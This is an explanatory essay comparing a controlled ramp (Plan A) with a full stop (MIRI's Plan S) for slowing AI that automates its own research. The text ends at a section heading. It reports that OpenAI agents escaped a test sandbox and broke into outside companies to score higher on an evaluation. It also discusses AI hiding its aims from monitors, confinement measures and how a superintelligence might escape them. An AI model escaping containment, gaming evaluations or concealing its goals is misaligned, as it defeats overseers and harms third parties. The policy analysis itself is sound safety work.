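# Controlled ramp or full stop: two ways to slow AI when it automates its own research

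## What is the choice between a controlled ramp and a full stop?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and managing training runs. AI companies already rely on it, and several aim to automate the whole process. Because better AI can speed up the development of still better AI, progress could accelerate until safety work can no longer keep up. Two kinds of proposals address this risk. A controlled ramp lets AI capabilities keep rising, but slowly, in steps that evaluators must judge safe. A full stop bans the development of AI more capable than today's, possibly for years or decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, the fullest version of the ramp, in July 2026. The fullest version of the stop is Plan S, a draft international agreement released in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence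 Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI.

### The feedback loop

A company can make its models more capable by training them with more computing power or by finding better algorithms and model designs, which get more capability from the same chips. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), treats capability as training compute multiplied by software gains, which Anthropic has sometimes called "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of two, a training run gives a result that once took twice the computing power.

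Chips arrive slowly because someone has to build the factories, data centers and power supply. Software gains come from labor and experiments, and AI can supply the labor as soon as a company has finished training it. This creates a feedback loop in which a better model does more of the research, the research yields new multipliers, and the multipliers go into the next model. If the loop runs fast enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress. The loop slows when there aren't enough chips to test new ideas. It also slows because the easy discoveries go first, so each new multiplier takes more work than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only while the labor from AI grows faster than the work needed for new discoveries.

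In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) divide the necessary labor into software engineering and research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running. The evidence on engineering is good. Given a fixed amount of time, Anthropic's models now clearly beat people at a task in speeding up AI training. The evidence on taste is thinner. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety that required them to propose and test their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for human researchers given a similar five to seven days, but the comparison covered only one problem and two people. Fist and colleagues also list reasons why even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, including shortages of chips or data and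 the possibility that skill at checkable tasks such as mathematics doesn't carry over to messier work.

### How far automation has gone

The best outside evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. AI companies give it access to their models but don't pay it for this work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

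METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica reports its tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. METR found no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further over the next year. People still run the process, though with a great deal of help from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as writing that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model.

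The factor of two is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Readers cannot resolve much of this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As late as August, Fist and colleagues pointed out that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. The most likely explanation is that outsiders were looking only at public models. In Mowshowitz's reading, the public models alone are consistent with a steady trend and a single jump when Anthropic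 released Claude Mythos, but the results no longer fit that pattern once unreleased models are included.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose software and chips each used to add one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four while chips still add one, software has to add three. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, allows for some uncertainty and takes the software speedup to be two- to threefold. But software progress needs experiments as well as labor. If the two matter about equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old path, research labor has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four- to ninefold. Discoveries have meanwhile become harder to make, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra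 calls the estimate very uncertain. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task) within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. METR excluded training compute as the cause, but companies also use chips for experiments, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling labor alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. After counting the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could reply that if a company buys chips because AI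 has made them worth buying, those chips are part of the loop too. Either way, if experiments need that much computing power, a limit on research compute (the chips used for experiments, automated researchers and training rather than for customers) would slow the loop even at a company with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two routes to the threshold under Anthropic's safety policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and even greater acceleration likely to follow. The policy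 requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling, and the company relied on its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. It has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

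A threshold that counts expectations is hard for outsiders to check, but there is a good reason to use one. By the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. Anthropic has admitted that it once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the line. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not yet". Months later, careful people with full data still could not tell for certain. Any regime that waits for proof of acceleration before starting a ramp or a stop will probably act late.

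### The word "pacing"

Rapid AI progress is a problem if other things can't keep up with it, and Fist and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. AI could become able to help design a dangerous virus before anyone has the countermeasures. Models could get better at evading monitoring faster than companies can improve it. And one company could have systems so far ahead of everything on sale to the public that it gains a dangerous amount of power. They consider all three plausible and hard to evaluate on present evidence.

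The worry about monitoring became concrete on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, and he later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and eventually passed 1,300.

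The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that acceleration may at some point become so high that the world will need to pace it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report.

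Pacing, in the broad sense, is any deliberate delay of the date at which developers reach a given level of capability, so a ramp and a stop both qualify. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines it in nearly the same way but adds that the delay applies within a particular jurisdiction, which may be one country or the whole world. Fist and colleagues object, with some justification, that the word is vague, and they propose a conditional version. Government would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would face incentives to move chips and staff from that research to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

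Progress under such a regime could still be much faster than it is today, because pacing slows progress relative to what automation would otherwise allow. Fist and colleagues use the release of Claude Mythos, which brought a marked jump in cybersecurity skill, as their yardstick. A rule that prevents a jump of that size every day could still allow progress well above the present rate. Two people can therefore both favor pacing even if one wants a decade without new models and the other would accept progress several times as fast as in 2026.

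### From race to ban

Both regimes impose a capability ceiling, the highest capability that anyone may develop at a given time. In a controlled ramp, the authorities raise the ceiling as evidence of safety comes in, while in a full stop it stays where it was when the ban began. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "red-lighting" to mean halting further progress and "green-lighting" to mean approving further steps once they are safe enough. A ramp requires the power to do both, while a stop requires only the power to red-light for as long as it lasts.

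Several positions lie between an uncontrolled race and a permanent ban, and they are easier to tell apart on a graph of the best AI's capability over time. In a race, the curve bends upward because each generation of AI shortens the work on the next, until chips, data or ideas run short. A slower continuous rise is also smooth but less steep, and it is achieved by restricting what goes into research. Regulators might limit the share of computing power that companies use for research, or impose a waiting period before a company may use a new model to build more capable ones (Amodei has promised a short one at Anthropic). Nobody has to approve individual models, so the curve can still steepen if software improves quickly enough.

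In its strict form, a controlled ramp rises in steps with holds between them. Developers advance to the current ceiling and stay there while evaluators study what they have built. Developers can take the next step only once there is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use in a given way. The length of each hold depends on how that evidence turns out.

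A pause with a planned restart holds AI capabilities flat until a date or condition that the parties fixed beforehand. Capabilities may then jump, because unused chips and untried methods, known as an overhang, have accumulated in the meantime. An open-ended ban also aims to hold capabilities flat, but with no set end. During such a ban, a covert project could build increasingly capable AI on the same number of hidden chips as algorithms improve. Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is harder to monitor or prevent than access to chips.

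In actual proposals, the two approaches overlap. Plan A opens with a pause of about a year, so its first year looks just like a stop on the graph. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also proposes that US regulation start with a temporary pause, until rules that let training resume are ready. Most advocates of a stop expect development to start again one day, so their line on the graph is also a staircase, with one very long step. A ramp becomes a ban if nobody ever writes a convincing safety case.

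The remaining difference is what the parties have agreed about continuing development. A ramp comes with a procedure for raising the ceiling, and everyone expects to use it fairly soon, with help from AI more capable than today's. Under a stop, continuing requires a new decision, and no one has promised when or whether it will come. Starting with a pause only postpones the choice between the two. Carlsmith thinks an international body for approving further development would be difficult to set up, partly because countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets with it. The parties could pause first and design that body later, but he warns that the postponed questions may become urgent quite quickly if the pause cannot hold everywhere for long.

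### What the comparison has to weigh

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, names three factors that the safe development of advanced AI depends on. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development carries. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. He argues that restraint matters because safety progress takes time, and people will fail if they don't have enough time to make each generation of AI safe before they build it. This applies even when AI does most of the safety research, since automated researchers also need time.

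A controlled ramp and a full stop are both forms of capability restraint, and Carlsmith's argument supports either. They differ in how they rely on his other two factors, risk evaluation and safety progress. A ramp depends heavily on risk evaluation, because one mistaken approval can let a dangerous system through, and it relies on increasingly capable AI to speed up safety progress. A stop depends much less on evaluators while it holds, but it leaves safety progress to human researchers and existing AI.

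The two regimes can be compared on four criteria. Useful labor is how much work, especially safety research, people can get from capable AI while the regime lasts. Safety margin is the gap between the systems the regime permits and those people could no longer control, allowing for evaluators' mistakes. Raising the limit on capability increases useful labor but reduces the safety margin. Verifiability is how well each party can confirm that the others are keeping to the limits without trusting them. Robustness to breakdown depends on how capable existing AI is when an agreement fails, how large an overhang has built up, and how quickly a renewed race could turn both into something nobody has tested.

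## How would a controlled ramp work?

Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes a controlled ramp through a story. The story runs year by year from 2027 to 2040, as the United States and China agree to stop racing and then raise the capability of AI together. Its six authors call the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They recommend that governments carry it out and predict what would happen if governments did. They don't expect it to happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that five of them put the chance at between 3 and 15%.

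Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it deliberately has America make only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The scenario therefore tests whether the plan would work if the US government wanted it, but is weak evidence on whether the government would want it.

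### Plans A to D

The letter comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research and one of the six authors. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he ranked ways of dealing with AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, based on how much political will exists and how much lead time it produces. Lead time is how long a developer can work on safety before less careful rivals catch up. Plan A assumes enough will for a strong international agreement, which provides about ten years. In Plan B there is no such agreement, but the US government takes the risk seriously and secures one to three years. In Plan C only the leading company cares enough to use its lead for safety, and that lead is one to nine months, probably at the low end. In Plan D even that company won't slow down, and safety depends on perhaps ten people inside it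 doing what they can.

*AI 2040* keeps the same letters for its plans, though in its Plan B the United States also sabotages China's AI program to widen the lead. Hamamoto reports new estimates that Eli Lifland, another of the authors, made for the 2026 versions.

| Plan | Who slows AI down | Time for safety work (Greenblatt) | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over (Lifland) | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (Lifland) |
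|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China, by agreement | About 10 years | About 6 years | 72% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C | The leading company | 1 to 9 months | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | Almost nobody | Close to none | About 1 year | 25% |

Greenblatt's column of times covers only the time available for safety work. Lifland's covers the whole period from AI that automates coding to AI that could seize control, which takes about a year even in an unrestrained race. He estimates that Plan A takes roughly five years longer than Plan D. His six-year figure for Plan A is a median across better and worse ways of carrying it out, whereas the scenario shows one that succeeds. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. He gave no figures for Plan S, so his estimates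 don't help in choosing between a ramp and a stop.

### The deal and the first pause

In the scenario, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 the US president proposes a deal and China accepts. Chinese leaders share American worries about lost jobs, social unrest and AI that escapes human control. They also fear what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first, and an enforced tie would suit them because they are behind in the race. The authors chose 2029 because the story needed a date, but they would like something like the deal soon, since they don't know how much time is left. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, expects AI to advance somewhat faster than the scenario shows.

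All new training runs pause for the first year, though companies may keep running their existing models for customers. Both countries declare their chips, send inspectors to each other's data centers and fit devices there to confirm that nobody is training new models. These measures are crude, but they let inspectors check compliance quickly and give the two governments time to write better rules. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined the agreement, whose members form a body called the Consortium.

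Training starts again in January 2030, provided that both sides trust their defenses against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who stole the best legal model's weights could run the model on hidden chips and use it for AI research with nobody watching. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the January date could slip, and that the two sides could stay paused as long as they were obviously not confident in their defenses. The plan does need them to agree eventually on whether they can prevent theft. A covert project might also copy some of a legal model's abilities without stealing any weights, by training its own model on the legal model's answers. Larsen, who led the work on the scenario, lists better limits on what a project could gain this way as an open problem.

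### Who raises the ceiling

Under Plan A, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but they must use monitored data centers and stay under the capability ceiling. The United States and China raise that ceiling together, at the same rate, and the new models are available to the whole world. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which is meant to prevent one company or government from controlling the only advanced AI. Larsen treats the opposite approach, a single international project with everyone else held well behind it, as a separate proposal called "CERN for AI".

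Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies and there is no global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. American and Chinese authorities therefore decide together whether to raise the ceiling. Other members of the Consortium follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as observers who don't really have a vote.

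Regulators would slow AI development whenever they needed to in order to have high confidence in safety. Their evidence would come from safety cases, which outsiders could check because companies would have to publish almost all of their research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques (ways of getting an AI's goals to match what people want) among the required disclosures. Data centers that serve customers would stay private. Rival companies and independent auditors could look for mistakes in a safety case, or for secret loyalties trained into a model. They would know far more than the public could learn from METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

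Even with publication, the two governments may interpret the same evidence differently. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for giving them hardly any options between complaining angrily and destroying each other's most valuable data centers. It adds that if bargaining power decides the outcome, there is little reason to expect wise decisions. This gap is serious because a ramp requires a new joint judgment at every step, and the evidence will rarely be clear. Anthropic and METR remained unsure about the pace of a single company, with no treaty at stake. Regulators in the scenario would also face an industry with, by Larsen's estimate, tens of trillions of dollars in incentives to resist them.

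### Why chips multiply while software is held back

If capability is training compute multiplied by software gains, regulators can slow it by limiting either factor. Plan A limits software gains and lets compute grow, so that most of the improvement between 2030 and 2035 comes from larger training runs.

The scenario's reporting rules imply that the world has AI chips equivalent to about 280 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) at the time of the deal. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as many. Davidson (2026), in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, puts the increase at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Companies can use the new chips to serve customers and to run AI systems that work on safety, but the rules limit how much computing power goes into research on new capabilities. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute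 makes an intelligence explosion six times slower.

The main reason to prefer chips is that people can undo the decision. If a large data center turns out to be dangerous, its owner can switch it off, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked. Better algorithms also help covert projects more than bigger legal data centers do. Suppose a covert project has one chip for every hundred that a legal company has. If a discovery cuts the number of chips needed for training by a factor of a hundred, the project can train what the legal company could train before. It gains nothing if the legal company makes its data center a hundred times larger. Larsen would like to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, because only legal projects could use them.

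Oversight is another reason. Developers might reach a given capability with a large model of a familiar type or with a smaller one built on a new method. Many of today's models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a monitor can read it. A more efficient design might do the same reasoning in streams of numbers that people can't interpret. Companies in a race have a strong motive to adopt such a design if it works better. Alexander expects that they would have no need to under Plan A, so monitors could keep reading the models' reasoning. The claim is only that large models of a known kind are easier to oversee than small, opaque ones. Size by itself doesn't make a model safe, and a model could learn to write reasoning that hides its aims.

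Critics doubt that regulators can hold software back at all, especially when companies must publish their research. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader argued that somebody will probably find and publish a much more efficient way for machines to learn, and that controlling giant data centers would then achieve little. The reader wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries. The project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Another participant also objected to secrecy, pointing out that if only American and Chinese officials knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could break the deal and run superintelligence without the other noticing.

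Larsen concedes that nobody knows how much software progress would slow if regulators limited only the largest experiments. If it would not slow much, he writes, the plan may need a different restriction, such as a limit on the total number of chips. That limit would be easier to enforce and would not build up computing power that developers could use if the race resumed. One participant in the launch discussion calls this version "Plan A*" and thinks that in many cases heavy restrictions on chips would gain 15 to 30 years without any attempt to stop algorithmic progress. But they would leave fewer chips for everything else, including safety research.

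### The hold at top-expert level

In 2035 AI equals or surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, describes a nearly total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities. The Consortium takes five years to reach this level after the restart, and the hold lasts another five. Alexander writes that the hold lasts about ten years, but that doesn't fit the scenario's dates.

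The roadmap sets the ceiling there so that developers have the most capable AI researchers they can still control. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls the project's own explanation "pretty fuzzy" and tries to reconstruct it. In its reconstruction, the later the slowdown comes, the more AI can speed up safety research, and the better human researchers can study systems like the ones they are worried about. Developers should therefore keep going until AI is just capable enough to take over safety research, then stop. This argument assumes that the available control methods keep the risk of catastrophe fairly low up to that point, an assumption the *Distillation* says the roadmap doesn't state. If AI becomes uncontrollable earlier, the Consortium will have set the ceiling too high.

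Some readers don't believe the hold could last. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one argues that millions of AI systems as able as top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. Someone replied by asking who would build it, since legal research is public and regulated, monitors would probably notice anyone using top-expert-level AI for secret AI research, and a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The critic answered that people would lose control of so many brilliant agents regardless of regulation. Rules on research don't address that objection, so the plan's answer has to come from how it confines the AI systems themselves.

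### Confinement before trust

A developer can argue that a powerful AI is safe to use by showing that it has good aims, or by showing that it couldn't do serious harm even if it had bad ones. Researchers call the second approach control, and Plan A relies on it throughout the hold. Alexander expects top-expert-level AI to be similar enough to today's systems for existing alignment methods to work fairly well, but the safety case doesn't depend on him being right.

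Good behavior is weak evidence that an AI can be trusted, because an AI with hidden aims also has good reason to behave well while people are testing it. It is easier to test whether an AI can be controlled. Evaluators assume that the AI is hostile, measure its skill at things like hacking and manipulation, and try to find out whether that skill would be enough for it to escape.

In the scenario, the best models run in data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices on their way in and out. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and refer anything suspicious to humans. Teams of people, and AI systems playing traitors, keep attacking the defenses to find weak points. Researchers also build a few misaligned models on purpose, under extreme precautions,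 to see what such systems would try. If an AI escapes or comes close, the authorities are prepared to bargain with it as well as fight it.

An AI monitor is useful only if it doesn't share the hidden aims of the AI it watches. Dozens of companies matter to the safety case partly because separately trained models are less likely to share such aims. But the plan's openness may reduce this benefit. If every company can read the others' methods, they may all adopt the best ones, and their models could end up with the same faults.

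The authors don't expect any of this to hold a superintelligence. Tests of confinement only show that it withstands the attacks that were tried, and the attackers are people and AI at the level of top experts, who can't try a plan that none of them is clever enough to think of. Human reviewers would also have to judge actions they no longer understand, and a superintelligence might persuade people to let it out. In Hamamoto's outline, safety cases based on control begin to reach their limits even during the hold, and the Consortium needs grounds for trust before it can go further.

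It has to get them with the help of AI systems it doesn't yet trust. Researchers first get whatever useful work they can from the confined models and use it to make later models more trustworthy. Once they have models that do honest alignment research, they can put far more labor into the problem than human researchers could supply. In the best case, Alexander writes, developers replace today's designs with more mathematical ones and prove that the new systems are aligned, or at least that they accept correction. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust AI in 2039.

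### Handoff and superintelligence

The handoff comes in 2040, when regulators gradually loosen the limits and people let AI systems run more and more institutions and equipment. Alexander describes elected or established leaders still making policy, while AI has the final say over things like nuclear weapons and can refuse an order to launch them as part of a coup. Before 2040, people could shut down the data centers if something went wrong. Afterward, they could no longer shut everything down, so a mistake about alignment would be permanent.

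Building superintelligence is a separate step with a higher standard of proof. An argument that top-expert-level AI is safe to trust doesn't show that a far more capable successor would be. In the scenario, the trusted AI systems start a careful advance toward superintelligence soon after handoff, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the story. If they reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should give them that long.

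If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the hold continues. The plan's 2040 date is a guess about when the work might be finished, and regulators are supposed to keep the ceiling where it is until they have high confidence. But a longer hold before handoff is much riskier than a long wait after it. Until trustworthy AI can protect the agreement, it depends on governments that may stop cooperating, and hidden chips become more useful every year as algorithms improve. One estimate from the project's side gives about even odds that the deal will have dissolved or badly degraded by 2040. The plan can't guarantee that handoff will be safe before that happens, so the Consortium might have to choose between trusting AI too early and relying on an agreement that is breaking down.

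Plan A's authors think it could fail. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even under the plan. Lifland is more pessimistic and gives a 28% chance that misaligned AI takes over despite an attempt at the plan. Both still prefer the plan to a race. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks people in a race are more likely than not to lose control, because they would be dealing with strange new systems that improved too quickly and did work nobody could follow.

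Axios' *First look* (2026) overstated the authors' certainty when it summed up their position as a belief that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. In the launch discussion, the project's side called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (November 2026) proposed a cap on research compute that they expected to delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They wrote that governments should use the year to set up a more durable regime, such as Plan A or Plan S.

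## How would a full stop work?

A full stop needs exact rules about what has to stop. Plan S, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets them out in fifteen articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries give up training more capable AI in return for being allowed to keep using the AI and chips they already have, under inspection. The United States and China would sign first and then bring in everyone else. The numbers in the proposal are best guesses for negotiators to revise. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the agreement could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but they saw no political will for it.

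### The limit on training

The draft limits how much computation can go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It sets a stricter limit on post-training, which is further training after a model's main run. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

| Threshold | Rule above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips | Time to reach it on 100,000 H100 chips |
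|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | About a week | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training only | Ban | About 10 weeks | About 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions | About 2 years | Under 3 hours |

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a training run that would cost around a million dollars. That is far below the frontier, and even below some models that were only near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had passed 10^25, beginning with GPT-4. Companies rarely publish such figures, but outside estimates for the largest models reach about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the draft's limit. Some frontier models of 2026 probably took less than 10^26, which could still be dozens of times the limit.

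Scher and colleagues limit training computation because developers can estimate it in advance. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, and afterward it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence requires, either. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. MIRI's main aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it expects the truly dangerous level to lie somewhere above the 2025 frontier. Because it can't tell how far above, it sets the limit below the frontier.

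A fixed limit also becomes less strict over time. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, and it thinks the recent trend is much faster. Even at the slower rate, 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve what took 3 × 10^24 a year earlier, which should be enough for a model at least as good as DeepSeek-V3. If governments took another year to sign and kept the same limit, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 in late 2025.

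Developers need permission to train new models using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They must first show their code and data to the agreement's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors must then be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. This rule covers every member country, so a Brazilian university would need both American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model. Inspectors check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list, and the technical staff can pause a run if the partly trained model shows worrying abilities.

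### Gathering the chips

A full stop works only if governments know where the chips are. The draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners keep their chips. A large data center stays where it is and admits inspectors, while a small company may have to move its machines to a shared site and use them remotely. The draft is inconsistent about the deadline, because an appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters. The appendix expects authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth.

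Factories may keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track each chip to a declared site, and the United States and China may agree to cap annual output. Inside the sites, inspectors need to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so connecting chips with slow cables can prevent training while still allowing inference. If inspectors can't determine what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch those chips off.

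Scher and colleagues considered a harsher version in which governments would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that then broke the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose most of its use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues preferred to keep the chips, so the stop would leave data centers that could exceed the training limit in a few hours if their owners ignored it.

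### The limit on research

Plan A also restricts research, mainly by limiting the computing power that goes into it, but it requires companies to publish almost everything they find. Plan S makes much of the same research illegal. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they make an exception here because more efficient algorithms would force inspectors to track ever smaller clusters. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, after three years a single H100 can do more than 16 could at the start. Inspectors would eventually have to track home computers, which Scher and colleagues don't think governments should monitor even if they could.

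Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
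- methods for spreading training across many sites, or for getting around the training limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could work on a controlled topic under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach, publish or assist prohibited work. Each country would set its own penalties, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Top AI companies have an estimated 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this oversight conceivable. A handful of people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

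### What stays allowed

People could keep using every model that existed when the agreement began, no matter how much computation went into it. They could also post-train these models, using up to 10^23 FLOP per run. The draft doesn't explain how to count several runs on the same model. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP need more work.

Narrow AI remains legal too. The draft permits and encourages research on drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Officials can exempt specific activities, such as training for self-driving cars, even from the 10^24 limit. Since new general-purpose models would have to be small, the best general AI would be whatever companies had finished before the ban. It could still become somewhat more useful as people learned to prompt and adapt it.

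Most safety research would remain legal. The restrictions cover only work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, so researchers could study how existing models reason, test them for deception and try to confine them. They could not train a more capable model to find out whether their methods still worked on it. If a new way of training models to be honest also made them more capable, it would be unclear whether the restrictions covered it. Officials would have to add it to the list of approved methods before anyone could try it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP. How much the restrictions would hold back safety research therefore depends on officials' decisions as well as the text of the agreement.

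The permission to run existing models was easier to defend in 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research very much, and they wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate that research. Once models can do a substantial part of it, they argue, governments have to control how people use existing models as well as which new ones they train. METR's finding that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that this point is close or has already passed. The draft would make it illegal to use a model for prohibited research, but its inspections are mostly designed to detect training. A government that adopted the text unchanged in late 2026 would therefore limit the size of new models more effectively than the search for better algorithms.

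### Who can change the rules

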